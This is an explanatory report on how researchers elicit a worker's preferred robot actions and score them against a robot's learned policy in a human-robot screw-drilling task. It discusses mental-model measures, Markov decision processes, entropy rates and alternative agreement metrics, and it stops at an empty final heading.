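# Asking people for their preferred actions and comparing the answers with a robot's learned policy

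## What is a mental model, and what does it mean to elicit one?

A robot that works beside a person needs a rule, called a policy, for what to do in every situation that can arise in the work. Engineers often let the robot learn its policy by training with that person. One way to check the learned policy is to ask the person what the robot should do in each situation and compare the answers with what the robot would do. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah, roboticists at MIT, developed this check in 2012 and 2013 by adapting a technique from psychologists who study human teams.

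Suppose two people are fastening a panel, and one sets screws into holes while her colleague drills them in. After a few weeks they hardly need to talk. Once she has set the left screw, she reaches for the next hole because she knows he will now drill the left one, and he keeps the drill clear of the next hole because he knows her hand is going there. If a robot arm replaces him, it may drill just as well, but she doesn't know whether it will start on the left screw at once or wait until all the screws are in. The robot can't predict her next move either, unless somebody has given it an estimate of her habits. *Human-robot cross-training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) used a similar task, in which a person placed screws in three positions and an industrial robot drilled them. Some participants liked to place all the screws from right to left and then have the robot drill them in the same order.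 Others wanted each screw placed and drilled before they moved on. Both ways are acceptable, so the robot can't tell from the task alone which one a person prefers.

Psychologists would say that the two human workers have a shared mental model, which the worker and the robot lack. The idea of an individual mental model came first. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed how researchers on machine control and on cognition used the term "mental model", found few explicit definitions, and proposed one based on what such models are for. They defined a mental model as whatever lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They were uneasy about this definition because, if "mental model" just means "knowledge", researchers can only discover that people "have to know something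 in order to perform their tasks".

Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas applied the idea to teams in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate smoothly without talking. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) quotes their later definition, in which shared mental models are knowledge structures that let team members "form accurate explanations and expectations for the task" and so coordinate with each other and adapt. The important word here is "expectations". *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* (Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas) argues that teammates with common knowledge can anticipate each other's needs without much explicit planning, which matters most when there is no time to plan. Part of that knowledge is procedural and covers the steps of the job, their order, and how a teammate's actions affect them.

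"Shared" is ambiguous, though. In *Measuring Team Knowledge*, Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000) point out that people can share a belief by all holding it, or share a dessert by dividing it up. Team knowledge involves both. A nurse and a surgeon need some knowledge in common, but the nurse doesn't need to know everything the surgeon knows, and if all the members of a team knew exactly the same things, there would be little reason to have a team. Stout and her co-authors make the same point with a fighter crew. The pilot doesn't need to know the details of how the radar works, but should notice when the flight officer who runs it needs information from the pilot. In the screw task, the worker doesn't need to know anything about motor torques. The overlap that matters is in who does what, and when, and this report uses "shared mental model" to mean that overlap.

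### Getting the model out of people's heads

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Eliciting one means getting a person to produce something observable, such as ratings, a diagram or a list of actions, from which a researcher can reconstruct part of the model. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list four common techniques in team research: similarity ratings, concept maps, rating scales and card sorting.

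*Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes an experiment that used some of these methods. The researchers had 96 pairs of students play a combat flight simulator. With help from experienced players, they first drew up eight concepts that mattered in the game, including "find the enemy", "avoid enemy fire" and "protect your teammate". For the similarity ratings, each student rated all 28 pairs of concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related), and the researchers correlated the two partners' ratings. For the concept map, each student put the eight concepts in the order the mission required them, and the researchers counted the links that the two partners' orderings shared.

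A rating scale is a cruder method that asks how strongly a person agrees with statements about the task. It measures how much they know, but not how they organise that knowledge. In card sorting, people take cards with concepts written on them and put the ones they think belong together into piles.

These techniques are not interchangeable, although researchers often treat them as if they were. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* cites three earlier studies that compared techniques, and the techniques did not agree closely enough in any of them to count as measures of the same thing. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies, only the techniques that captured how people organise their knowledge predicted how team members worked together. A similarity score therefore depends on the technique used, and another technique might well have ranked the same teams differently.

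An older worry is whether asking works at all. Rouse and Morris thought that what people say about their own thinking is useful but far from conclusive. It can reveal what someone is thinking about, but reveals much less about how they are processing it. Some knowledge is also very hard to put into words, and they cite air traffic controllers who had trouble describing their "picture" of the traffic. As a rule of thumb, they held that asking works better when people use their model consciously, as they do when assembling a device or solving a physics problem. Deciding which screw should come next seems to be a conscious task of this kind, so the method seems fairly well suited to it.

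### Writing down who does what

Robotics borrowed the technique from a study of simulated tank crews. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, formed 79 three-person tank platoons of undergraduates and studied how briefings and training changed what the members knew about working together. As Nikolaidis and Shah describe the procedure, each member wrote down a sequence of actions, for themselves and their teammates, that would complete the mission. The researchers then measured how much the members' sequences overlapped.

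*Evaluating shared mental model measures* classes this as a form of concept mapping, scored by the number of links in common. A different scoring rule can give a different similarity. Suppose one member writes "scout, report, advance, fire" for a teammate and another writes "report, scout, advance, fire". If a link is one action followed directly by another, each list has three links and they share only "advance, then fire", so the lists are one-third similar. Comparing them position by position instead gives two matches out of four, which makes them one-half similar.

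This technique appeals to roboticists more than the others because a robot's policy specifies an action for each situation, and a person can write down actions too. Nikolaidis and Shah could therefore treat the robot as one more team member whose list they already had. They could not have compared ratings this way, because an industrial robot has no ratings of how closely "find the enemy" relates to "protect your teammate". They also adopted a definition from Marks's research group, in which a mental model of teamwork includes knowledge of "who should do what at particular points in time", and looked for a way to write that knowledge down for a machine.

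### States, actions and policies

They chose the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task in which someone must act repeatedly without being sure what will happen next. It has four parts, and a simplified screw task with only two holes illustrates them all.

A *state* is a configuration of the world that matters for the task. Here each hole is empty, holds a loose screw or holds a drilled one, so two holes give nine states. Three holes would give 27, so asking about every state could become a problem as holes are added. An *action* is something the robot can do: drill the left screw, drill the right screw, or wait.

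A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. In Nikolaidis and Shah's version, all the uncertainty comes from the person, so these probabilities are the robot's model of its partner. Suppose there is a loose screw on the left, the right hole is empty, and the robot drills the left screw. If the worker has placed a screw in the right hole in the meantime on eight out of ten such occasions, the robot can estimate a 0.8 chance of finding a loose screw there and a 0.2 chance of finding the hole still empty.

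A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a state, and it is where somebody's idea of doing the job well enters. A *policy*, finally, assigns an action to every state. The two styles of working that Nikolaidis and Shah's participants described come out, in the two-hole version, roughly like this:

| State | Policy "drill at once" | Policy "wait for all the screws" |
|---|---|---|
| Both holes empty | Wait | Wait |
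| Loose screw on the left, right hole empty | Drill left | Wait |
| Left hole empty, loose screw on the right | Drill right | Wait |
| Loose screws in both holes | Drill left | Drill left |
| Left screw drilled, right hole empty | Wait | Wait |
| Left screw drilled, loose screw on the right | Drill right | Drill right |

The table leaves out three states: the mirror images of its last two rows, and the finished job. Two quite different ways of working match in all but two rows, though the worker would notice the difference within seconds.

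A computer can use the rewards and transition probabilities to work out the *optimal policy*, the one that collects the most reward over the whole task. This can mean passing up a reward now to earn more later. Suppose drilling a screw earns 2 points, except that drilling the first screw when both are already in place earns 5, because this worker likes to place both screws before any drilling starts. If only the left screw is in place but not yet drilled, the robot could drill it for 2 points and drill the other later for 2 more, a total of 4. If it waits until both are in place, it earns nothing now but gets 5 points for the first screw and 2 for the second, a total of 7, so it should wait.

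That sum only works if the worker places the second screw while the robot waits. If the transition probability of her doing so is zero, because she always holds back until the robot has drilled the first, then the robot gains nothing by waiting and should drill. The reward function is the same in both cases. A robot can therefore end up with the wrong policy because it is wrong about what the worker values or about what she will do.

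Nikolaidis and Shah treat these quantities as the robot's side of a shared mental model, with the optimal policy representing the robot's own role and the transition probabilities representing its knowledge of the person's role. I think this is more a practical way to represent a mental model than a discovery about minds. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), counts a team's goals, processes, roles and expectations as part of its shared mental model, and a table of actions and probabilities covers only some of these. The table does provide a list of the robot's actions that someone can compare with a list written by a person.

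When we move from tank crews to robots, a written sequence is no longer enough, because it covers only the states that arise when the task goes to plan. A robot's policy also covers the states that arise when the worker drops a screw or changes her mind, and a single sequence doesn't show which actions the person would prefer in them.

### Wanting, expecting and doing it yourself

Once the states are laid out, we can point to one and ask the person at least three questions about the robot, which people don't clearly distinguish in ordinary speech. "What do you want the robot to do here?" elicits the *preferred action*, "What do you expect it to do?" elicits the *expected action*, and "What would you do in its place?" elicits the person's *own action*.

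In one state of the full task with three holes, there are loose screws on the left and in the middle, and the worker is about to put a screw into the right-hand hole. She can give three different answers about this state without being confused or careless. She wants the robot to drill the left screw, because that keeps the drill farthest from her hand. She expects it to wait, because it has waited in every round so far until all three screws were in. If she were holding the drill herself, she would drill the middle screw, which is the easiest to reach from where the driller stands, and she would trust herself to stop if a colleague's hand came too close.

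If the robot's learned policy is to wait, it agrees perfectly with what she expects but not at all with what she wants or what she would do herself. A researcher who asked the wrong question could report that the robot and the worker understand each other completely when the robot is doing something she doesn't want.

Nikolaidis and Shah do not distinguish between the three. They say that participants marked the actions they thought the human and the robot "should do", and that the resulting score shows how well the robot's policy matches the person's preference. They also write that the robot's actions need to match the person's expectations. Yet the robot learns from the person's own actions, since the two swap roles for half of the training and the person does the drilling. Treating the three as the same may matter little in this task, because the only real choice is when to drill which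 screw, and somebody who likes the screws drilled one by one will probably drill them that way themselves. That assumption becomes less safe the more the robot's body, speed or risks differ from the person's.

The mix-up also affects what the word "model" can mean here. By Rouse and Morris's definition, a worker who has watched the robot wait three times and correctly predicts that it will wait a fourth time has a good mental model of it, even if the waiting annoys her. If she then says that she wants it to drill, comparing her answer with its policy will show a real mismatch between her wishes and the robot's behaviour, even though she understands the robot well. The difference is easier to overlook with human teammates, because two people who have agreed on a plan will usually both want it and expect it. There is no such agreement with a robot, so whoever asks the questions has to decide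 which of the three answers they want and word the question to get it.

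## How does a person state a preferred policy to a robot?

Nikolaidis and Shah questioned people who had just trained for the three-hole screw task with an industrial robot named Abbie. The holes are labelled A, B and C. The researchers had already tried their training method in a virtual environment (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012, *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training*). For the 2013 experiment, they recruited 36 people at MIT, who trained with a simulated Abbie and then worked beside the real one.

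The participant places three screws and Abbie drills them. The only fixed rule is that a screw has to be in its hole before Abbie can drill it, which leaves 90 possible orders if one operation happens at a time. *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues) reports some of the orders that participants preferred. One participant wanted to place the screws in the order B, A, C and have Abbie drill them in the same order while the placing was still under way. Another chose A, C, B, with Abbie drilling after each placement. The most common strategy, reported by 20 of the 36 participants, was to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one.

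### From a description to a table

Before any training, each participant described their preferred way of doing the job, aloud and in writing. The researchers then picked a starting policy for Abbie that clearly differed from it. For example, if someone wanted Abbie to drill each screw immediately, Abbie started by waiting until all the screws were in. Everyone therefore first experienced Abbie doing something other than what they had just described. If Abbie had started with the participant's own policy, the researchers could not have learned anything about the training from a perfect match at the end.

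A free description is enough for choosing a starting policy, because the researchers only needed a coarse difference. It is too imprecise for a state-by-state check, so after training and before meeting the real robot, the participants used an interactive tool. It showed them the workbench in one configuration after another until the job was complete. For each configuration, they chose a placing action for themselves and the drilling action they preferred Abbie to take alongside it.

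The robot's model has two parts, its policy and its estimate of what the person will do. A researcher can compare the drilling choices with the policy and the placing choices with the estimate, although the similarity score uses only the drilling choices.

It makes sense to ask a worker for her own action and the robot's together, because what she wants from the drill may depend on where her hand is going. She may be happy for Abbie to drill A while she reaches for a distant hole, but not while her fingers are right beside the bit. Abbie's policy can't include that condition, because it assigns a drilling action to the configuration alone, and in the training algorithm the robot acts before it observes what the person does. An answer such as "drill A while I place C" is therefore suitable for the robot only if she does place C.

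### A worked example

Take a participant who wants Abbie to drill each screw as soon as it is in, in the order A, B, C, while she carries on placing. Nikolaidis and colleagues name the first few configurations that matter for this preference, and the rest follow from them. Her answers would look like this:

| Workbench | She places | She wants Abbie to | Next configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three holes empty | A | Wait | A loose, B and C empty |
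| A loose, B and C empty | B | Drill A | A drilled, B loose, C empty |
| A drilled, B loose, C empty | C | Drill B | A and B drilled, C loose |
| A and B drilled, C loose | Nothing (none left) | Drill C | All three drilled |

Four pairs of choices are enough to state the preferred policy. Abbie has nothing to drill in the first row, and any sensible robot would drill C in the last row, so the middle two rows contain nearly all the information.

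Another participant might describe her preference in the same words, "drill each screw as soon as it is in", but want to keep her hands off the bench until the drill has stopped. If she can choose to place nothing, her second row would read "place nothing, drill A", the bench would then be "A drilled, B and C empty", and her table would need six rows instead of four. The two people's tables differ in the placing column of the second row, even though their descriptions are identical.

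### Asking before or after training

Asking before training gets an answer that the robot hasn't influenced. But the person has never worked with the robot and may not know how she will feel about reaching past a moving drill. After training she knows more, but she may also have got used to the robot's habits. Nikolaidis and Shah describe the chance for the person to adapt to the robot too as a key feature of swapping roles. This adaptation makes it harder to check what the robot has learned, because a good match between her answer and the robot's policy after training can mean that the robot learned her policy or that she adopted the robot's.

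The researchers asked both times, but in different forms, so they couldn't compare the two answers for each configuration. Using the tool twice would allow that. If she chooses "drill A" in the second row both times and Abbie still waits, the robot has failed to learn. If she chooses "drill A" at first and "wait" afterwards, and Abbie waits, she is the one who changed. This could well happen, since 8 of the 36 participants changed their preference during the experiment. People who answer the same questionnaire twice may remember their first answers and stick to them to be consistent, but that still seems a smaller problem than not knowing who adapted to whom.

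The instruction that went with the tool was also ambiguous. Participants were to choose the drilling action they preferred "based on the training they had together". They could take this as a question about what they wanted, now that they had some experience, or about what would happen next, given how they and the robot had been working. Participants who took it the second way would be giving something close to the action they expected rather than the one they preferred.

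The two readings give the same answer for people whose robot had learned well, but they differ for somebody like the fourth subject listed by Nikolaidis and colleagues. This person wanted to place the screws in the order B, C, A, with the robot drilling each one while the next went in, and trained the robot by rewarding or penalising its actions. The participant was consistent in every round, but the robot learned to drill only screw B early and then wait for the remaining screws before drilling again. The instruction leaves unclear whether this person should choose the drilling they had asked for or the waiting they had seen, because the word "preference" suggests the first and "training" suggests the second.

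If some participants answered with what they expected Abbie to do instead of what they wanted, their answers would match the robot's policy more closely than they should. It is hard to say which training method this would favour. It could inflate the match most for a badly trained robot, because a well-trained one already does what the person wants. But people who swapped roles and held the drill themselves may have become better at predicting the robot, which would inflate their match more. Asking two questions for each configuration, one about what the person wants and one about what they expect, would remove the ambiguity. In the worked example, that makes eight questions about the drill instead of four, which is little extra work.

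### The configurations nobody asked about

In 19 of the 27 possible configurations, at least one screw is loose, so the robot has a decision to make. The table above covers three of those 19. Nikolaidis and Shah used only the configurations on the participant's preferred path to the end of the job. This keeps the questioning short and close to how people think about a job, as a series of steps.

The participant's four answers don't tell Abbie what to do if she makes a small mistake. Suppose she places A and then, while Abbie drills it, absent-mindedly puts the next screw into C. Now A is drilled, B is empty and C is loose. If she cares about drilling promptly, Abbie should drill C, but if she cares about the order A, B, C, perhaps because it helps her keep track of the job, Abbie should wait for B. Both rules produce exactly the four answers in the table, so a robot that matches all four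 may still do the wrong thing the first time she makes a mistake.

Such slips matter for trained robots. In his 2014 master's thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*, Nikolaidis found that the policies learned in training were not robust when people's behaviour changed afterwards. Asking only about the preferred path would not have revealed this. One could ask about all 19 configurations here, but some would strike people as odd and get careless answers. A shorter option is to ask about the preferred path and the few configurations that a single mistake by either partner would produce.

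The preferred path may also include configurations the participant never saw in training. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that a robot which hasn't yet learned to drill promptly never reaches most of the configurations on this participant's path. She places A, Abbie waits, she places B, and the bench now holds two loose screws, a configuration that is not in her table. If she had swapped roles with Abbie, she could have drilled A herself and seen the configuration in the third row. If she had only given rewards and the robot had kept waiting, she would be answering about a configuration that was new to her. Two participants could thus give the same answer to the same picture, though one had practised the step and the other had only imagined it.

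### No way to say "I don't mind"

The tool collected one preferred drilling action for each configuration. A person who likes to place all three screws first may not care which one Abbie drills first, but she has to pick one. If she picks A, a robot that would start with C counts as disagreeing with her, even though she would be just as content with it. Her choice also determines the next configuration, so she never gets to say what she would want if Abbie had started with a different screw.

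Nikolaidis and Shah knew that this was a simplification and left the case of people with several preferences to future work. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014), a later paper from the same group, defines a person's type less strictly, as their preference for a subset of the robot's task-related actions. The person may have no particular view on the other actions.

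Firm and loose preferences may often apply to different levels of a job. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) studied people assembling IKEA furniture and argued that workers may share a preferred order for the sub-tasks but differ in the sequence of single actions. This finding is about differences between people, and someone can feel strongly about a small step. Still, it suggests that a questionnaire asking only about single actions records "drill promptly" and "start with A" as if they were equally important. Letting people tick every action they would accept would distinguish firm preferences from loose ones, but matches would have to be counted differently because a configuration could then have two right answers.

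### When the preferred action is hard to name

All of this assumes that people who know how they want the work to go can also name the robot action that achieves this. That is easy with a drill, but it was not easy in a 2015 experiment by Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*). A robot held a box, and the participant had to refinish one of its sides from each of four standing positions. In one condition, participants told the robot aloud how to shift or tilt the box, one small move at a time. In another, the robot inferred from the participant's hand movements where they would probably want the box.

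When people gave the commands themselves, they finished significantly faster from the far-left position, where a few simple moves were enough, but significantly slower from the middle-left and far-right positions. The average times over all positions were close, at 107 seconds with spoken commands and 103 seconds with the inferring robot. The standard deviation was 33 seconds with spoken commands and 8 seconds with the inferring robot. Some participants gave short, direct series of commands, while others took several redundant steps. One said that she "had to think how to rotate the box".

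These people were commanding a robot in real time, which is harder than choosing from a menu after training, but their redundant moves show a problem that a questionnaire could also have. A participant who turns the box the wrong way and then back knows where she wants it and is searching for the moves that get it there. If a researcher recorded all her commands, including the mistaken turn, as her preferred actions, a robot that moved the box straight to the right place would score badly against them. In a task like this, it would be better to ask for the preferred position of the box and leave the moves to the robot.

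People can also demonstrate what they want. In the procedure of Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, a new worker demonstrates a few complete sequences, including the actions the robot should take, and the robot uses them to estimate which of a small number of working styles she has. The researchers can also get the robot's part of such sequences by watching two people do the job together. A demonstration produces the same kind of table as the questionnaire, with the same gaps, because it also covers only the configurations along one path. People may still have to name the robot's actions. In the box experiment, 15 earlier participants had to specify the robot's moves to provide training data before the robot could infer anyone's preference.

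## How is the stated policy compared with the one the robot learned?

The robot's policy is the same kind of table as the one a person's answers produce, so the simplest comparison is to count the rows that agree. Nikolaidis and Shah do this and also calculate how uncertain the robot is about the person's next move. They calculate the two numbers from different parts of what the robot has learned.

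### What the robot has learned

The policy covers the robot's own role. The transition probabilities cover the person's role and start as guesses. Before training, the designer gives the robot some imaginary observations, for example that a worker facing an empty bench has started once with each of the three holes. During training, the robot adds its real observations to these and divides each count by the total to estimate the probabilities. Nikolaidis and Shah call the size of the imaginary sample the pre-observation count. The designer chooses a larger count when more confident that the initial guess will fit a new worker, which makes the robot slower to change its estimates.

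The robot, Abbie, keeps separate counts of what the person does after each of the robot's own actions. Once screw A is in place, for example, it keeps one set of counts for what the person does if it drills the screw and another for what the person does if it waits. A robot that always waits collects plenty of evidence for the second set and none for the first.

Nikolaidis writes in his thesis that this part of the model holds the robot's expectation over "the preferred human actions". But the counts record what people did, which need not be what they preferred. If the tray of screws is next to hole C, a worker may start with C every time without caring where she starts, and the robot will learn to expect C. That expectation is enough to keep the drill out of her way, but it isn't evidence that she would object to starting elsewhere.

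The computer calculates the policy by value iteration, which repeatedly revises an estimate of each state's value until the estimates settle. A reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much as the same reward now. The result, which Nikolaidis and Shah call the optimal policy, is optimal only for the rewards stored in the robot. Those rewards may differ from the person's, which is why the policy needs to be compared with her answers.

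One of the two groups in the experiment trained a robot that had no transition probabilities. Its learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), turned the participant's rewards and penalties directly into a value for each action in each state. To compare the groups, the researchers calculated the missing probabilities from the record of the training. For these participants, the second number shows what a robot could have predicted from that record, but it had no influence on what Abbie did.

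### Counting the matches

Nikolaidis and Shah define mental model similarity as a ratio:

similarity = (required robot actions on which the elicited and learned policies agree) ÷ (robot actions required to finish the task)

Take the participant who wants Abbie to drill each screw as soon as it is in place, in the order A, B, C. Suppose Abbie's policy is still to wait until all three screws are in place and then drill them in that order.

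| Workbench | She wants Abbie to | Abbie's policy | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loose, B and C empty | Drill A | Wait | No |
| A drilled, B loose, C empty | Drill B | Wait | No |
| A and B drilled, C loose | Drill C | Drill C | Yes |

One of the three drilling actions matches, so the similarity is 1/3. The table leaves out the empty bench because there is nothing to drill. If it were included as a fourth row, the action would be "wait" in both policies and the similarity would be 2/4.

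This robot passes through the third of the three states but never reaches the second, because C is always in its hole before A is drilled. Someone who only watched the two of them work would have to look up the middle row in the policy.

If the robot never entered a state during training, nobody corrected its action there, and the policy's entry for that state depends largely on the values the robot started with. Since Abbie started with a policy that differed from the participant's, the entry for an unvisited state is likely to be a mismatch. It is still fair to count it, because Abbie really would wait if it found the bench in that state. But the two mismatches come from a single habit, so a score of 1/3 overstates how much has gone wrong.

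The reverse case is more troubling. Suppose a participant wants to place all three screws before any drilling starts, but Abbie drills each one as soon as it is in. The participant asks for drilling only once all three screws are in place, and in those states Abbie would also drill A, then B, then C. The similarity is therefore 3/3, even though Abbie would start drilling while the participant was still reaching across the bench. The score leaves out this early drilling because it happens in states where the participant's answer was "wait", and the score counts only the drilling actions that the task requires.

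This may have affected the published scores, depending on which actions the researchers counted. They define the ratio over "robot actions" when they introduce it but over "drilling actions" when they report the results. If waiting counts as an action, the six states on this participant's path give four matches and a score of 0.67. Anyone who repeats the method should count the waits, because telling the robot to wait is also an instruction.

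### How uncertain is the robot about the person?

The second number is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next step of a random process. Nikolaidis and Shah expected it to fall as the person and the robot settled into a routine. The formula is:

H(X) = − Σₛ μ(s) Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) log T(s, π(s), s′)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. T(s, π(s), s′) is the robot's estimate of the probability that the bench will next be in state s′ if it is now in state s and the robot takes the action π(s). The logarithm, with the minus sign from the front, turns this probability into a measure of surprise. With logarithms to base 2, surprise is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability 1 has 0 bits of surprise, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Multiplying each surprise by its probability and adding up over all the possible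 next states gives the average surprise for that step, which is its entropy. The outer sum then averages the entropy over states, weighting each state s by μ(s). X is the whole process, in which the robot's actions follow a fixed rule and only the person's are uncertain.

Suppose the bench is empty, Abbie is waiting, and the worker will place a screw in A, B or C. With one imaginary observation of each, all three are equally likely, and the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. She then starts with A in three rounds running. The counts are now 4, 1 and 1, the probabilities are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the entropy is

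(4/6 × 0.585) + (1/6 × 2.585) + (1/6 × 2.585) = 1.25 bits,

a fall of 21%. If the designer had given the robot ten imaginary observations of each hole, the same three rounds would leave counts of 13, 10 and 10 and an entropy of 1.57 bits, a fall of less than 1%. Nikolaidis and Shah report percentage changes because the starting entropy varies from one preferred policy to another. That makes participants easier to compare, but only if their robots all started with the same imaginary sample.

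Entropy measures only how certain the robot's estimate is, so a low value doesn't mean that the estimate is right. If the robot gives hole A a probability of 1, the entropy is zero even if the worker is about to reach for C. Testing the estimates requires measuring how surprising her real actions are. With the probabilities above, placing A has a surprise of 0.585 bits and placing C has a surprise of 2.585 bits. The average surprise over a few new rounds would show whether the robot can predict her.

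In this formula, π is the elicited policy, not the learned one. The researchers calculated how uncertain the robot would be about the person's next action if it did what she preferred, using only the states on her preferred path. The robot that always waits has never drilled A with the other two holes empty, so its estimate of what she does next in that case is still the designer's guess, however regular her habits are. Nikolaidis and colleagues use this to explain why the entropy rate barely changed for a participant whose robot never learned to drill promptly. A high entropy rate can therefore mean either that the person is unpredictable or that the robot has never tried what she wants.

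The 2013 paper describes this measure as the convergence of the human's and the robot's mental models. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) calls it "robot mental model convergence", which fits better because every probability in the formula is the robot's.

### Averaging over a job that ends

The weights μ(s) come from the stationary distribution, which is the share of time that a process spends in each state in the long run. This makes sense for a process that never ends, such as the weather, but the screw task ends when the last screw is drilled. The bench then stays as it is, so in the long run the process spends all its time in the finished state. Nothing uncertain happens there, so the formula, taken literally, gives an entropy rate of zero for every robot and every participant.

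Nikolaidis and Shah do not say how they dealt with this. The usual solution is to pretend that an empty bench arrives as soon as a job is finished, so that the process repeats. Each state's weight then depends on how often the process reaches it, which depends on the robot's estimates.

If the calculation includes only the states on the preferred path, this can make the total uncertainty rise as the worker becomes more predictable. The first two states on that path are the empty bench with Abbie waiting and "A loose" with Abbie drilling. In the second, the worker may place B, place C or hold off. If the robot always waited during training, its uncertainty in the second state stays at 1.585 bits. After the worker has started with A three times, the entropy of the first state falls from 1.585 to 1.25 bits, as before, but the probability the robot gives to reaching the second state rises from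 1/3 to 4/6. With each state weighted by its chance of occurring, the total for the two rises from 2.11 to 2.31 bits per job.

The rise is an artefact. States that begin with B or C have become less likely, and including them would more than cancel the rise. Giving the states on the path equal weight also avoids the problem, and the average then falls from 1.585 to 1.42 bits. Because the choice of weights can reverse the direction of the result, a study that uses the entropy rate for a job that ends needs to state its weights.

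### Better ways to score agreement

The similarity ratio is much simpler but coarse. With three drilling actions, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one careless click by the participant changes it by a third. The realistic range is even narrower, because almost any robot will drill the last remaining screw. One training group averaged 0.75, which no single member can have scored.

The comparison is somewhat less coarse if the robot's policy gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice. A robot that would drill with probability 0.45 and wait with probability 0.55 is close to what someone who prefers to drill promptly wants, and one that would drill with probability 0.01 is not. If both policies are counted as "wait", the ratio is the same for both. The surprise measure for the preferred action is 1.15 bits under the first policy and 6.64 bits under the second. Abbie's policy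 gave only one action per state, so using probabilities would have required a different kind of policy.

**Weighting the states.** The ratio also counts every mismatch equally. A researcher can give each state a weight w(s), let m(s) be 1 if the two policies agree there and 0 if they don't, and calculate

weighted similarity = Σ w(s) m(s) ÷ Σ w(s).

An obvious choice for w(s) is how often the state occurs, which depends on whether Abbie follows the participant's wishes or its own policy. If Abbie follows the participant's wishes, each state in the A, B, C example occurs once, and the score stays at 1/3. If Abbie follows its own policy of waiting, "A drilled, B loose, C empty" never occurs and gets a weight of zero. The score then rises to 1/2 because waiting keeps Abbie out of a state where it would have made a mistake. Abbie also spends time in "A and B loose, C empty", which the participant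 was never asked about. Weights based on the robot's own behaviour are worth using only if the questionnaire also covers the states that behaviour leads to.

The weights could also reflect harm. Starting the drill while her fingers are next to the bit might count ten times as much as starting it on the wrong screw. Somebody has to choose that number, but leaving the ratio unweighted is also a choice, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

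**Allowing for chance.** Two policies can agree by luck, especially when there are few options. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a robot matches 0.75 of the answers and chance alone would produce 0.5, kappa is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.5, meaning the robot achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus reported kappa to show how consistently the two of them had classified the studies they pooled. They agreed 92.3% of the time on how each study represented the structure of people's knowledge, with a kappa of 0.89. The correction for chance made little difference there because these figures imply that chance alone would have produced only about 30% agreement.

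For a robot, it is hard to decide what "chance" means. The usual method estimates chance agreement from how often each party uses each action. The participant in the A, B, C example uses "drill A", "drill B" and "drill C" once each, and the waiting robot uses "wait" twice and "drill C" once. They share only "drill C", so the expected agreement is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and kappa is 0.25. But this method treats "drill C" as possible in every row, although C is still an empty hole in two of them.

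A more realistic baseline is a robot that tosses a coin to choose between drilling and waiting while there are screws still to come, and drills the last one because otherwise the job would never end. It matches two of the three answers half the time and the other one every time, so its expected agreement is 2/3. Against this baseline, the waiting robot's kappa is −1. On the same three rows, Abbie is therefore slightly better than chance or much worse than a coin, depending on the baseline. For such a small task, printing the expected agreement next to the ratio is probably more informative than combining them into one figure.

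**Accepting more than one answer.** Letting people tick every action they would accept removes the penalty for equally good alternatives. If A(s) is the set they tick in state s, the score for n states becomes

acceptability = (number of states in which the robot's action belongs to A(s)) ÷ n.

A person who ticks every action will then give any robot a perfect score. That score is right if she has no preference, but it isn't evidence that the robot learned anything. The correction for chance helps because a robot that picks at random already scores 2/3 when she accepts two actions out of three.

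**Measuring what a mismatch costs.** All of these scores treat agreement as a matter of yes or no, with or without weights. A different approach is to ask how much worse off the person is with the robot's policy than with her own:

value lost = V(elicited policy) − V(learned policy)

V is the total reward a policy is expected to earn over the whole job, according to the person's reward and not the robot's. The two-hole task from the start of the report shows how much using V can change the result of the comparison. A robot that waited until both screws were in earned 7 points, while one that drilled each screw as soon as it was in earned 4. Suppose the worker's stated policy is for the robot to wait and then drill the left screw before the right.

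| Robot's policy | Similarity, drilling actions only | Similarity, waits included | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills each screw at once | 2/2 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Waits for both, then starts on the right | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |

Only the value lost ranks the two robots correctly. The original ratio ranks the robot that spoils her way of working above the one that departs from it only in a detail that doesn't matter to her. Counting the waits is better, but it produces a tie.

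The drawback is that it needs a reward function, and the questionnaire collects only actions. Many different rewards would lead to the same preferred actions, so her answers alone don't show whether a mismatch would bother her slightly or a lot. Using the robot's own reward wouldn't help, because the learned policy is by construction the best one under that reward, and the robot would appear to lose nothing whatever it did. The robot's reward values also don't measure how strongly a participant feels. When she takes over the drill, the training algorithm adds the same fixed amount to the reward of each action she performs, however much she cares about it.

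The researcher therefore has to ask for something more, such as a choice between two complete runs of the job or a rating of how bad each mismatch would be. With three or four rows, this takes a minute or two. For a task this size, listing the rows with a rating next to each mismatch would be more informative than any of the single scores.

### Does a higher score make a better team?

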